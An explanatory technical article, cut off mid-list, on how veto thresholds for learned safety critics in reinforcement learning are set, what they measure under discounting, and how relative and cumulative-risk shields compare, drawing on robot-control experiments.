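# Setting and adapting veto thresholds on learned safety critics

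## How a safety critic vetoes an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. On a physical machine, the errors can be expensive, as when a walking robot falls or an arm knocks over the object it should lift. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates, before the agent acts, how likely an action is to lead to such a failure later on. If the estimate is at or below a cut-off, called the veto threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, it does something else. The experiments that established this method date from 2020, and nearly all of them used simulated robots.

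### The constrained problem

At each time step, the agent observes a state s (such as joint angles or a camera image) and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which usually gives a probability to every action in every state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

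A second signal, c, marks safety: it is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. A violation occurs when the agent actually enters a state where c is 1. In one simulated task from *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a gripper has to pull a red block out from among its neighbours, and tilting any block by 15 degrees or more counts as a violation. A yes-or-no signal like this is easy for a designer to specify. As Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues argue in *Learning to be Safe* (2020), it is hard to write down in advance which movements will make a robot fall, but easy to tell that it has fallen. The drawback is that c stays at 0 until failure, when it is too late to choose a different action.

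One could simply subtract a large penalty from the reward at each violation. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, objected that a penalty generally teaches the agent to avoid unsafe states but leaves the designer ignorant of how probable a violation still is. They wanted a limit on that probability which a user could set directly. The result is a constrained problem:

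maximise the expected return of the policy, subject to: risk of the policy ≤ limit.

The idea goes back a little further, to 2001, when Geibel defined risk in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* as the probability of entering a fatal state. In the full procedure, given in the 2005 paper, the agent learns both the value and the risk of each action and ranks actions by ξ × value − risk. The weight ξ starts at 0, so the agent first learns something close to the least risky policy available. If even that policy breaks the limit, the search has no acceptable policy to start from. Otherwise, ξ rises in small steps, with a round of relearning after each, until the risk in some state of interest passes the limit. Dividing the ranking by ξ gives value − (1/ξ) × risk, so the procedure amounts to starting with a very large weight on risk and gradually reducing it. On a six-by-six grid, where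 21% of moves went astray and the limit was 0.13, the search stopped at ξ = 0.64, which is a weight of about 1.56 on risk. Geibel and Wysotzki also applied the method to a simulated feed tank upstream of a distillation column. The procedure limits the risk of a whole policy from chosen starting states but never vetoes a single action. The work of 2020 added a limit on each action.

### The critic and its recursion

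A safety critic, written Q_C(s,a), scores the risk of a future violation after taking action a in state s. Its definition refers to itself one step later:

Q_C(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_C(s′,a′)]

Here c is the violation signal for the current state s, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent takes there. E is the average over the randomness in the environment's response and in the policy's choice of action. The safety discount γ_risk, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a violation for each step it lies in the future. The factor (1 − c) removes the future term once a violation has happened, because the episode ends there. Each episode therefore contains at most one violation, so the score cannot exceed 1.

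If an action is certain to put the agent in an unsafe state at the next step, the next score is 1, so the present score is γ_risk. One step further back it is γ_risk squared, and so on. The recursion yields the probability of ever committing a violation when γ_risk is 1 and a smaller number when γ_risk is lower, so the actual probability of failure that a given threshold implies depends on this discount. Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk without a discount. They also considered a discounted version, because it lets their algorithm converge, but suggested that the undiscounted risk could still be compared with the limit.

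In the 2020 methods, the critic is a neural network. Each training step takes a stored transition (s, a, s′, c), computes the right-hand side of the recursion with a slowly changing copy of the network, and moves the network's output for (s, a) towards the result. Over many transitions, the value of 1 assigned to an unsafe state spreads backwards to the actions that tend to lead there.

The critic needs examples of violations to learn from. For the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded 20,000 transitions, 363 of which contained a violation, and trained the critic on these before the agent tried anything. Srinivasan and colleagues trained theirs in a practice environment where failures do no harm. Their critic contains no information about reward, so it can be reused on a new task. They trained it while a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then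 used it while the robot learned to walk at 0.4. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) allow the critic to start with no recorded data and accept that the agent must then fail a few times.

The score also depends on the policy that chooses later actions. A careful first action scores as dangerous if a reckless policy takes over afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore wanted the critic to describe an agent whose later actions also pass through the veto, and they collected their training data with such an agent. However, their implementation draws a′ in the recursion from the unfiltered policy, because early in training the critic rated most actions as failures and the veto rejected safe ones. Thananjeyan and colleagues train on the behaviour of the complete system, including the veto and fallback.

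Some designs are deliberately cautious. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher score. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes scores up for actions the current policy favours and down for actions already in the data, so the critic tends to overestimate risk. A threshold of 0.1 is therefore stricter on their critic than on an unbiased one.

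### One decision, step by step

Suppose a four-legged robot is learning to walk faster with a veto threshold ε of 0.1, the default used by Srinivasan and colleagues. The task policy, which is trained to maximize reward, proposes a moderate stride. The critic scores that stride at 0.04 in the current state, which is below ε, so the motors execute it. At the next step the task policy proposes a longer stride, which scores 0.17. This is above ε, so the critic vetoes the stride and a fallback supplies another action. In both cases, the environment then returns a new state, a reward and a value of c, which are stored for the next round of training.

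The veto threshold ε is the highest critic value at which the agent still executes a proposed action. Srinivasan and colleagues write the same rule as a mask on the policy, which gives every action with a critic value above ε probability zero and scales up the remaining probabilities proportionally so that they sum to one.

Such a rule can go wrong through a false veto, which rejects an action that would not have led to a violation, or a missed violation, which follows an action the critic allowed. Missed violations appear in the data as a 1 in the violation signal, but false vetoes mostly go unrecorded because nobody finds out what the rejected action would have done. A missed violation does not always mean the critic was wrong. With ε at 0.1 and no discount, the designer has agreed to allow an action with a true risk of 0.08, and such an action will sometimes lead to a violation.

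### What the agent does after a veto

The easiest fallback is to sample again from the task policy. In SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method from Srinivasan and colleagues, the agent draws a batch of candidate actions from the task policy, discards those that score above ε and picks among the rest, with weights based on the task policy's probabilities. The agent keeps pursuing the task, but with fewer actions to choose from. During the practice phase, it looks for actions that score just under ε, because these give the most information about where the boundary between safe and unsafe actually lies.

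When every candidate fails, SQRL executes the one with the lowest score, as does CSC, the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. So ε limits only what passes without intervention, and in a bad enough state the agent executes an action that scores above it. The safety proof for SQRL excludes this case by assuming that every safe state offers some action leading to another safe state. Even where such an action exists, resampling can find it only if the task policy gives it a reasonable probability, and a policy that has converged on risky actions may not. In the experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues, the lowest-risk action typically steadied the robot, but the agent earned little further reward in that episode.

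In CSC's pseudocode, the agent executes the first sample that passes. The accompanying text instead has it repeat the draw for 100 iterations and take the lowest-scoring sample that passes, or the lowest-scoring sample overall if none does. Read literally, the text has the agent take the lowest-scoring sample in either case, so ε does not affect the choice.

Recovery RL switches control to a second policy, the recovery policy, which is trained only to minimize the critic's score. Thananjeyan and colleagues built it in two forms. In the model-free form, a network outputs an action directly. In the model-based form, the agent plans five to fifteen steps ahead through a learned model of the environment and chooses the sequence with the lowest total score. Unlike resampling, a recovery policy can produce actions that the task policy would never propose. But the agent executes the recovery action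 without checking it against ε, and since the recovery policy learns from the same critic that triggered the veto, an error in the critic can affect both the veto and the recovery action. On the block tasks, the model-based form did much better than the model-free one, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's inaccuracy.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also counted how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In the block task, the share was 95% with the model-free form and 98% with the model-based one, so the critic had nearly always intervened and the recovery had failed. In the version with a moving obstacle, the shares were 55% and 27%. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the share was zero, so the critic had missed every violation. Lowering the threshold ε is an obvious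 thing to try for missed violations, but it can help with failed recoveries only by starting recovery sooner. The count does not fully separate the two problems, because a veto that came too late is counted as a failure of the recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues add that where a good recovery policy is hard to learn, the veto could call a human supervisor instead.

A fallback also complicates the task policy's learning. After a veto, the agent executes an action that the task policy did not propose. If the training data record only the executed action, the task policy never learns the result of its proposal. Recovery RL stores the outcome under the proposed action, so the task policy learns as if proposing a dangerous action produced whatever the recovery policy does. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. SQRL deals with the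 problem through the policy's objective, which involves a second number called a threshold.

### Three numbers called "the threshold"

During fine-tuning on the new task, SQRL trains the task policy to maximise, on average, the reward plus the term λ · (ε − Q_C(s,a)), along with a bonus for varied behaviour. The Lagrange multiplier λ weights the estimated risk, rising while the average risk exceeds the limit ε and falling otherwise. The term encourages the task policy to propose actions that will pass the veto, but it limits only the average risk. For example, a policy whose actions score 0 nine times out of ten and 0.9 the tenth time has a mean risk of 0.09, which satisfies a limit of 0.1, but a veto at 0.1 would stop one action in ten.

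Bharadhwaj and colleagues use χ for the failure budget, the expected number of failures allowed per episode. An episode ends at the first failure, so χ is also the allowed probability that an episode fails, and a χ of 0.03 allows three failed episodes in a hundred. χ does not directly limit the risk of any single action. CSC uses a separate threshold, ε, for that, and recalculates it from χ and the recent failure rate.

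The three methods share out their symbols differently:

| | SQRL | Recovery RL | CSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each proposed action | ε | ε | ε |
| Limit on mean risk in the policy's objective | ε again | none; the task policy pursues reward alone | χ |
| Limit in the statement of the problem | ε, on the expected rate of unsafe states | ε, on the risk at the start of the episode | χ, on failures per episode |

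Bharadhwaj and colleagues vary χ when they report results for stricter and looser "safety thresholds". When Srinivasan and colleagues vary their threshold, they change both the veto and the effect of a term in the task policy's objective, so a change in behaviour could come from either. The comparisons in Recovery RL help a little to separate the two, because they include a version with the objective term but no veto, and a version of SQRL with both.

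## What the threshold measures

The critic discounts later violations, so a veto threshold of 0.1 doesn't guarantee that at most one episode in ten will end in failure. SQRL discounts them steeply, and at its default γ_risk of 0.7, an agent can pass the check at every step and still fail in most of its episodes.

### How far ahead the threshold reaches

An action that makes a violation certain k steps later, whatever the agent does in between, scores γ_risk^k. The agent vetoes it only if

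γ_risk^k > ε, which is the same as k < ln ε / ln γ_risk.

With the defaults of Srinivasan and colleagues, an ε of 0.1 and a γ_risk of 0.7, the right-hand side is 6.46. The agent therefore refuses an action that leads to certain failure six steps ahead, which scores 0.118, but takes one that leads to certain failure seven steps ahead, which scores 0.082. (These figures and the unsourced ones below are arithmetic, not experimental results.) Episodes for the simulated walking robot last up to 500 steps. In the navigation task, which has 30-step episodes and a γ_risk of 0.65, the threshold catches a certain failure at most five steps ahead.

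A veto at six steps is early enough only if the agent can still avoid failure at that point. It works for a stumbling robot that can recover as late as three steps before it would hit the ground, but it comes too late for a vehicle that needs ten steps to brake.

An uncertain failure must be closer than a certain one to trigger a veto. A failure with probability p after k steps adds p · γ_risk^k to the score, so the agent vetoes an action with a 50% chance of failure only if that failure is at most four steps away. It accepts an action with a 14% chance of failure at the next step if no danger follows.

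One can also work backwards from a score to a probability. Every failure within the next k steps has a weight of at least γ_risk^k in the score. The chance of failing within k steps is therefore at most the score divided by γ_risk^k. For a γ_risk of 0.7 this gives:

| Steps ahead (k) | Score of a certain failure after k steps | Highest possible chance of failing within k steps, given a score of 0.1 |
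|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.343 | 29% |
| 6 | 0.118 | 85% |
| 7 | 0.082 | no limit |

The discounted score can be read as a probability, but of a different event. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes a discounted limit of this kind as a weighted average over horizons of different lengths, with short horizons weighted most. If the robot had a 30% chance of being switched off at each step, a score at a γ_risk of 0.7 would be the probability that it fails before being switched off. The switch-off would come after only about 2.3 steps on average.

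In the navigation task, Srinivasan and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.2 and 0.05, and described 0.2 as a maximum failure probability. The lower threshold made the agent more cautious. It took the long way round two lava pits, whereas at 0.2 it went straight between them. But these thresholds don't correspond to failing in 20% or 5% of episodes. At that task's discount, using 0.2 amounts to vetoing actions that lead to certain failure within three steps, and using 0.05 extends this to six steps.

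### Small risks that add up

Now take an agent whose every action carries the same small chance h of immediate failure. After each action, the next score is 1 with probability h, and otherwise the agent is back where it started, with the same score as before. The recursion becomes

Q_C = γ_risk · [h + (1 − h) · Q_C], so Q_C = γ_risk · h / (1 − γ_risk · (1 − h)).

With h at 4% and γ_risk at 0.7, the score is 0.028 / 0.328, or 0.085. This is below 0.1, so the agent executes the action. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it does the same again. The chance of surviving 30 such steps is 0.96^30, or 29%, so about 71% of episodes end in failure, even though every action scored below the threshold and the critic made no error.

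For the agent to fail in only 10% of 30-step episodes, its risk per step would have to be about 0.35%. An action with that risk scores 0.008, so the threshold would have to be about twelve times lower.

Removing the discount is not always an option. In a task with no fixed end, any constant risk eventually leads to failure, so with γ_risk at 1 the formula gives a score of 1 for every h above zero, and the agent would refuse every action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues faced the same problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). Their shield is a filter that blocks actions based on risks it looks up in a table. They calculate these risks without a learned critic, using model checking, which computes exact probabilities from a model of the environment. Because the long-run probability of a violation is often 1, they count only violations within a fixed number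 of steps, ten in their experiments.

A fixed horizon gives full weight to events inside it and none to later ones. In the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player must avoid ghosts, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent won no games with or without the shield. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the horizon, because looking ten steps ahead does not keep the ghosts from encircling the player. The mazes with more ghosts were also larger, so the horizon may not be the whole explanation.

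### When ε does limit failures per episode

The simple reading of ε is correct if there is no discount, the episode ends at the first violation, the critic is exact for the system that actually acts, and the first action scores at most ε.

Geibel and Wysotzki proved that an episode's expected cost equals its probability of failure if the episode ends at its first violation and the cost of that violation is not discounted. The total cost is then either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability that it is 1. With γ_risk at 1, the score of the first action is therefore the probability that the episode fails, as Thananjeyan and colleagues also note, and keeping that score at or below ε limits the probability directly.

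An exact score for the first action already accounts for whatever the later vetoes will prevent, so the argument doesn't need to treat them separately. The limit still holds if bad luck leads to a state where every action scores above ε, because the first score averages over lucky and unlucky episodes.

Exactness is the hardest condition to meet because the score depends on the task policy, which changes with every training update. A critic that was exact before an update still describes the old policy afterward.

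Srinivasan and colleagues prove a different bound for SQRL. It covers every policy that the agent passes through while learning the new task, and it has the form

E[c_0 + γ_risk · c_1 + γ_risk² · c_2 + …] < ε,

where c_t is the violation signal at step t. This is a limit on the discounted sum. Even where the theorem holds, then, the table above shows how little it implies about actual failures: with the default settings, it places no limit on the chance of failing within seven steps or more.

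The proof rests on four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues adopt for the analysis and not for their experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- The practice data cover everything the agent meets in the new task.
- Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.
- Any transition into an unsafe state has either a probability of zero or a probability above ε.

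The assumption about transition probabilities excludes the agent with a 4% risk per step. It requires risk to appear in amounts large enough for the critic to flag, so small risks cannot build up. Even under this assumption, discounting raises the immediate risk needed to guarantee a veto. At a γ_risk of 0.7, a veto is guaranteed only if the immediate risk exceeds ε / γ_risk, or about 14%.

The assumption about safe actions is also weaker than the proof needs. If every action in a state has a 15% chance of immediate failure and otherwise leads to another safe state, the assumption holds. But each action scores at least 0.105, so the veto rejects them all and the bound no longer applies.

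### Scores on other scales

Some critics estimate a number of violations instead of a probability. If an episode continues after a violation, as when a robot scrapes a wall and drives on, the undiscounted score is the expected number of violations and can exceed 1. Limiting this number also limits the chance of at least one scrape, because every episode with a scrape has a count of at least 1. But a 10% chance of one scrape and a 1% chance of ten scrapes both give an expected count of 0.1, so the limit doesn't distinguish frequent small failures from rare bad ones.

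Critics differ more when they are based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. The designer supplies a signed safety margin, such as a car's distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a collision. The critic estimates the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the agent behaves as safely as it can after this action, so a low score means danger. The usual fixed rule executes the proposed action if its score is at least ε, a safety margin in the units of the score, and raising ε makes the agent more careful. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes this rule, then replaces it with a threshold that adapts to the critic's errors.

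Even the sign of a critic's score is a convention. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of harm that is positive in unsafe states, and its critic estimates the highest harm still to come. The method accepts an action if its score plus a margin is at most zero.

| What the critic estimates | The agent executes the action if | To make the agent more careful |
|---|---|---|
| Probability or expected number of violations | score ≤ ε | lower ε |
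| Smallest future safety margin (Huriot and colleagues) | score ≥ ε | raise ε |
| Largest future harm (Zhang and colleagues) | score + margin ≤ 0 | raise the margin |

A margin critic's score indicates how close the agent will come to failure, or how bad the failure will be, which a yes-or-no violation signal cannot show. An ε of 0.1 on such a critic therefore does not mean a 10% chance of failure.

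The discount affects these critics as well. In the version Huriot and colleagues use, each update mixes the present margin, with weight 1 − γ_risk, with the worst margin to come, with weight γ_risk. Suppose the margin is 1 until a crash and −1 at the crash. If a crash is certain in k steps, the score is 1 − 2γ_risk^k. At a γ_risk of 0.7, the score is slightly positive two steps before the crash, so a threshold of zero would let the action through. At 0.99, the score stays negative up to 68 steps before. A real margin usually shrinks as the obstacle approaches, which gives an earlier warning. Still, because of the discount and the network's errors, Zhang and colleagues treat a score on the safe side of zero as a practical estimate, not a certificate.

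### Thresholds relative to the safest action

All the thresholds so far are absolute, meaning the agent compares an action's score with a fixed number regardless of which other actions are available. This is a problem when every action is risky. If the three available actions have risks of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60, a threshold of 0.1 rejects them all without distinguishing the tolerable ones from the worst.

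Jansen and colleagues therefore judge an action against the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 only the safest actions pass, and at 0 everything does. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options. With δ at 0.8, the shield allows risks of 0.30 and 0.35 in the state above and blocks 0.60.

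A ratio threshold becomes very strict where there is little danger. If the safest action has a risk of 0.001, the same δ blocks an action with a risk of 0.002, and if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any. Using a difference avoids this problem. Wagener and colleagues veto an action if its estimated score exceeds that of a backup policy's action in the same state by more than a margin η. With η at 0.1, an action with a risk of 0.002 passes easily.

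Other researchers combine the two kinds of threshold. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows only actions that meet an absolute limit. If none do, it allows every action whose risk is within κ of the lowest. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar rule for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. SQRL's lowest-risk fallback is close to the case where κ is 0.

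The rules part company in three made-up states. The table assumes that the backup policy takes the safest action.

| Rule | Risks 0.001, 0.002, 0.02 | Risks 0.05, 0.14, 0.30 | Risks 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, ε = 0.1 | allows all | allows 0.05 | allows none |
| Ratio, δ = 0.8 | allows 0.001 | allows 0.05 | allows 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Difference, η = 0.1 | allows all | allows 0.05 and 0.14 | allows 0.30 and 0.35 |
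| Absolute limit of 0.1, then κ = 0.1 | allows all | allows 0.05 | allows 0.30 and 0.35 |

With an absolute threshold, the agent reacts to how dangerous its situation is, whereas with a relative one it reacts to how much danger the action adds, which is closer to what a veto can change. If the backup policy has a danger score of 0.95, a difference threshold of 0.1 lets every action through. This is reasonable because handing over control would reduce the danger very little. The drawback is that the agent can be no safer than the backup policy it is compared with. Wagener and colleagues guarantee only that the trained policy is as safe as the backup policy, up to an error that depends on how well the agent has learned.

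The combined rule still depends on how the designer treats uncertainty about the risk. Brorholt and colleagues estimate the environment's probabilities while the agent learns, so each action has a range of possible risks. In their example, an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A shield blocks the action if it uses the upper end of the range and allows it if it uses the lower end.

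### Risk already taken

None of these rules accounts for the risks the agent has already taken. An agent that always chooses an action four percentage points riskier than the safest one passes a difference threshold of 0.05 at every step. If the safest action carries no risk, this agent, like the 4% agent above, fails in 71% of its 30-step episodes. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that their risk values assume the best possible choices from the next step on, so a run of bad choices can still make a violation very likely. They also consider assuming the worst possible choices and applying an absolute limit, which would guarantee safety but might leave the agent with no permitted action.

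*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the risks of allowed actions add up. In one example, an agent chooses twice between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of failure, then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. The limit on the probability of failure over the whole run is 0.2. If the agent is assumed to act as safely as possible afterwards, each risky action has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so an absolute threshold of 0.2 allows it both times. An agent that takes both risky actions fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above the limit.

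One of their solutions is to track how much risk the agent's choices have added so far. The safest possible run has a risk of 0.1, which leaves 0.1 before the limit. The risky action at the first choice adds 0.09. Taking it again would add another 0.081 (0.09 times the 90% chance of getting that far), so the shield blocks it. Heck and colleagues call this an optimistic shield because it assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in all the situations that did not arise. It never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it cannot guarantee that every policy it lets through does so.

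They also prove that this compromise is unavoidable. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. An acceptable policy can take the fatal action in one room but not in both. Whether the shield should block the fatal action in one room therefore depends on what the agent would have done in the other, which the shield cannot observe.

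In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent's state includes a safety level, and with each action the agent also chooses the levels for the states that may follow. The shield restricts these choices so that any policy based on the current state and level is guaranteed to meet the overall limit.

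## Rejected exploration against violations

Even a shield that computes risks exactly must sometimes reject behaviour that would have met the limit. A learned critic adds errors, rejecting some actions that carry almost no risk and allowing others that lead to failure. Lowering the veto threshold ε prevents some violations but also blocks safe actions that the agent might have learned from.

### Two errors and one threshold

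A critic with a threshold is a classifier that sorts proposed actions into those to execute and those to veto. Take an invented batch of 10,000 proposals, of which 200 would lead to a violation if the agent carried them out. A designer tries two thresholds on the same critic:

| | Strict ε | Loose ε |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions vetoed (of 200) | 190 | 160 |
| Missed violations | 10 | 40 |
| False vetoes (of 9,800 safe actions) | 1,960 | 490 |
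| Share of vetoes that stop a dangerous action | 9% | 25% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one raises missed violations from 10 to 40 and cuts lost safe actions by three quarters. The strict threshold catches 30 more dangerous actions but refuses 1,470 more safe ones, or 49 for each extra catch. The loose threshold refuses only about three safe actions for each dangerous one it catches. The ratio rises as the threshold tightens because the easiest dangerous actions to catch have very high scores, which few safe actions share, while at lower scores the two kinds overlap more. The strict threshold is therefore worth using only if a violation does more harm than the loss of 49 safe actions.

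The number of safe actions rejected for each extra dangerous one caught also depends on how often the task policy proposes something dangerous. Suppose training reduces dangerous proposals to 20 in 10,000, while the critic's error rates stay the same. The strict threshold catches 19 of them and the loose one 16. To catch those three extra, the strict threshold rejects 1,497 more safe actions, or 499 for each. The same threshold can therefore be a good tradeoff early in training and a poor one later.

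The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of dangerous actions caught against the share of safe actions refused as ε varies. Choosing ε means choosing a point on this curve. To reduce both errors at once, the designer needs a critic that better separates dangerous actions from safe ones.

The example treats each action as either dangerous or safe, but most real risks involve chance. If the agent refuses 100 actions that each carry a true risk of 20%, about 80 of the refusals are false vetoes, even with a perfect critic. The example also gives every lost action the same value. A false veto does little harm when the agent can resample and find a similar action, but it makes the task impossible when the refused action is the only one that grasps the block or presses the button. Every veto also prevents the critic from learning from the action's outcome.

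### What stricter settings did in the 2020 experiments

Srinivasan and colleagues' navigation test is a simple example of the trade-off. The agent went around the lava pits at an ε of 0.05 and between them at 0.2. The direct route between the pits is a narrow bridge, and random noise disturbs the agent's movements, so it can fall in even when it aims straight. The detour is safer but earns less reward.

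This is evidence about little more than the direction of the effect. The test used two thresholds in one environment, and the result is a drawing of the agent's paths, which Srinivasan and colleagues describe as consistent across several trials. They give no failure rate for either threshold, so readers can't calculate how many successful crossings the agent gave up for each fall it avoided. It is also unclear whether the detour came from vetoes or from the ε in SQRL's policy objective.

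Other results from the same experiments show that caution can also help the agent learn. In the walking task, a robot trained without a safety critic fell about three times as often as one trained with SQRL, which fell in around 5% of cases. Falls ended episodes early with little reward, so the performance of the robot without a critic dropped sharply at several points in training. SQRL learned faster and more steadily. When a simulated five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube, however, SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods but by the end performed worse than the unconstrained agent. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can be overly cautious. Where a violation ends the episode, then, too much caution and too little both reduce reward. Loosening ε improves task performance only until the extra failures lose more reward than the extra freedom gains.

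Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested strictness more widely, though they varied the failure budget χ and not ε itself. They used five simulated environments:

- a point robot that crosses a maze with traps
- a car that does the same
- a robot arm that pushes an upright block without toppling it
- the same arm pushing a block without letting it leave a marked area
- a four-legged robot that walks without falling

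They ran each setting four times, changing only the random seed. In every environment, a lower χ led to fewer failures per episode and a slower rise in reward. The appendix gives the full results as learning curves, one for each value of χ. The curves clearly show the direction of the tradeoff, but not how much reward is lost for each failure avoided.

Even with χ at 0, the agent failed quite often early in training. CSC's formula for ε then gives a threshold of zero or below, so almost nothing passes and the agent takes the lowest-scoring sample at nearly every step. This is the strictest possible veto, but an untrained critic's scores are a poor guide to risk, so the lowest-scoring action may not be safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also attribute the early failures to the critic's errors, and they report that failures drop below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

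χ affects both the veto and the policy objective, so the sweep does not separate their effects either. The slower learning could come from vetoed actions, a heavier penalty on risk, or both.

### A bound that does not explain the slowdown

Bharadhwaj and colleagues offer a theorem as support for the slower learning. It limits the gap between the best achievable return and the return after T policy updates:

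gap ≤ log|A| / (ηT) + 1 / ((1 − γ)² T) + K · Σλ / (ηT),

where K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4 · √(2δ) · γ / (1 − γ)².

Here |A| is the number of possible actions, η is the learning rate, γ is the discount on future rewards and δ is the largest change allowed to the policy in one update. Σλ is the sum of the Lagrange multiplier over all updates so far. The safety constraint adds only the third term. A lower χ makes K larger, which loosens the bound, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues take this to mean slower convergence.

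With the values used in the experiments, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second part of K is about 5,600. Tightening χ from 0.05 to 0 adds 0.05 to that, an increase of less than 0.001%, which is too small to produce a visible difference between learning curves.

Any sizeable effect must therefore come through λ. This is plausible because under a stricter limit the constraint stays violated longer, the dual update keeps λ higher, and the task policy gives up more reward to reduce risk. But the theorem does not derive Σλ from χ. Bharadhwaj and colleagues treat the sum as bounded on the grounds that λ only falls during training, but a dual update raises λ for as long as the constraint is violated.

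Their appendix weakens the explanation further. With γ at 0.99, χ at 0.05 and no sampling error, they calculate that the safety term turns negative for any δ above 0.00000001. The δ in their experiments was a million times larger. A negative term would tighten the bound, which would suggest that the constraint speeds up learning, but the sweep found the opposite. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the gap, which can rise without the actual gap growing, so the slowdown seen in the experiments still needs an explanation.

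### Violations that a stricter threshold cannot remove

A veto prevents a violation only if the fallback then succeeds. Suppose that in the invented batch the fallback fails after half of the justified vetoes and does no harm after the false ones:

| | Strict ε | Loose ε |
|---|---|---|
| Violations after an allowed action | 10 | 40 |
| Violations after a failed fallback | 95 | 80 |
| All violations | 105 | 120 |
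| Share with the fallback already active | 90% | 67% |

The stricter threshold now reduces violations by an eighth instead of three quarters, with the same 1,470 additional false vetoes. It rejects 98 additional safe actions for each violation it prevents, twice as many as before. This ratio is even higher if the fallback sometimes causes a violation when it replaces a safe action.

Failed fallbacks, where a violation happens with the recovery policy already in control, were common in Recovery RL. They account for over 95% of violations in the block task. Thananjeyan and colleagues also measured their share in two simulated mazes. When the agent knew its position, the share was 83% with the model-free recovery policy and 86% with the model-based one. When it saw only camera images, the shares were 72% and 58%.

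It is impossible to tell from these shares whether a lower ε would have helped by triggering earlier vetoes, because late vetoes count against the recovery policy. A block that was already tipping at the time of the veto looks the same in the data as one that the recovery policy knocked over. Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high shares encouraging because the critic at least recognised the danger.

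The share also depends on ε. The fallback is equally unreliable in both columns of the table above, but the share rises from 67% to 90% at the stricter threshold because the critic accepts fewer dangerous actions. A high share is therefore weak evidence of a bad recovery policy unless someone repeats the count at several thresholds.

On the physical robot, every violation followed an allowed action, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, but only if the critic had scored those actions as riskier than most safe ones. Thananjeyan and colleagues had already set ε to 0.05 in this task. If the critic gave the violating actions a score of 0.01, the designer would have to lower ε below that, and the agent might then refuse nearly every movement. They concluded that the critic's quality was the bottleneck.

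Raising the safety discount γ_risk also produces earlier vetoes, because distant failures then weigh more. Thananjeyan and colleagues mapped the critic's scores in the navigation tasks for several values of γ_risk. At higher values, the scores rose more gradually towards an obstacle, which gives the agent more warning. At the highest values, high scores covered so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart, which leads to false vetoes.

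### Changing the critic instead of the threshold

If the critic is at fault, better training can reduce both errors, whereas changing ε only trades one for the other. The simplest remedy is more data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave CSC 1,000 examples from the car maze, labelled safe or unsafe, before training, and failures fell considerably. The comparison methods also improved, but by less.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), whose training is meant to make it pessimistic only where its estimates are uncertain or the predicted cost is high. Bethell and colleagues argue that a conservative critic like CSC's raises its scores almost everywhere, so that merely unfamiliar actions look as bad as dangerous ones. This also harms the task policy, which learns from how the score changes between actions. If all the scores are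 high and nearly equal, the policy can't learn from them which actions are safer.

USC estimates a running total of costs, such as 0.2 for each contact with a hazard, instead of the probability of a single violation. Its training has three parts:

1. For each stored example, USC calculates how strongly the critic's parameters depend on it. A high value means that the critic has little other evidence about that kind of situation, so its estimate is uncertain.
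2. USC adds a term for caution to the usual training objective and weights it by this uncertainty. The weight doubles if the predicted cost is above the average of the current batch. The term compares the recorded action with others drawn at random from the whole range of actions, because a careful policy would seldom propose the costly ones.
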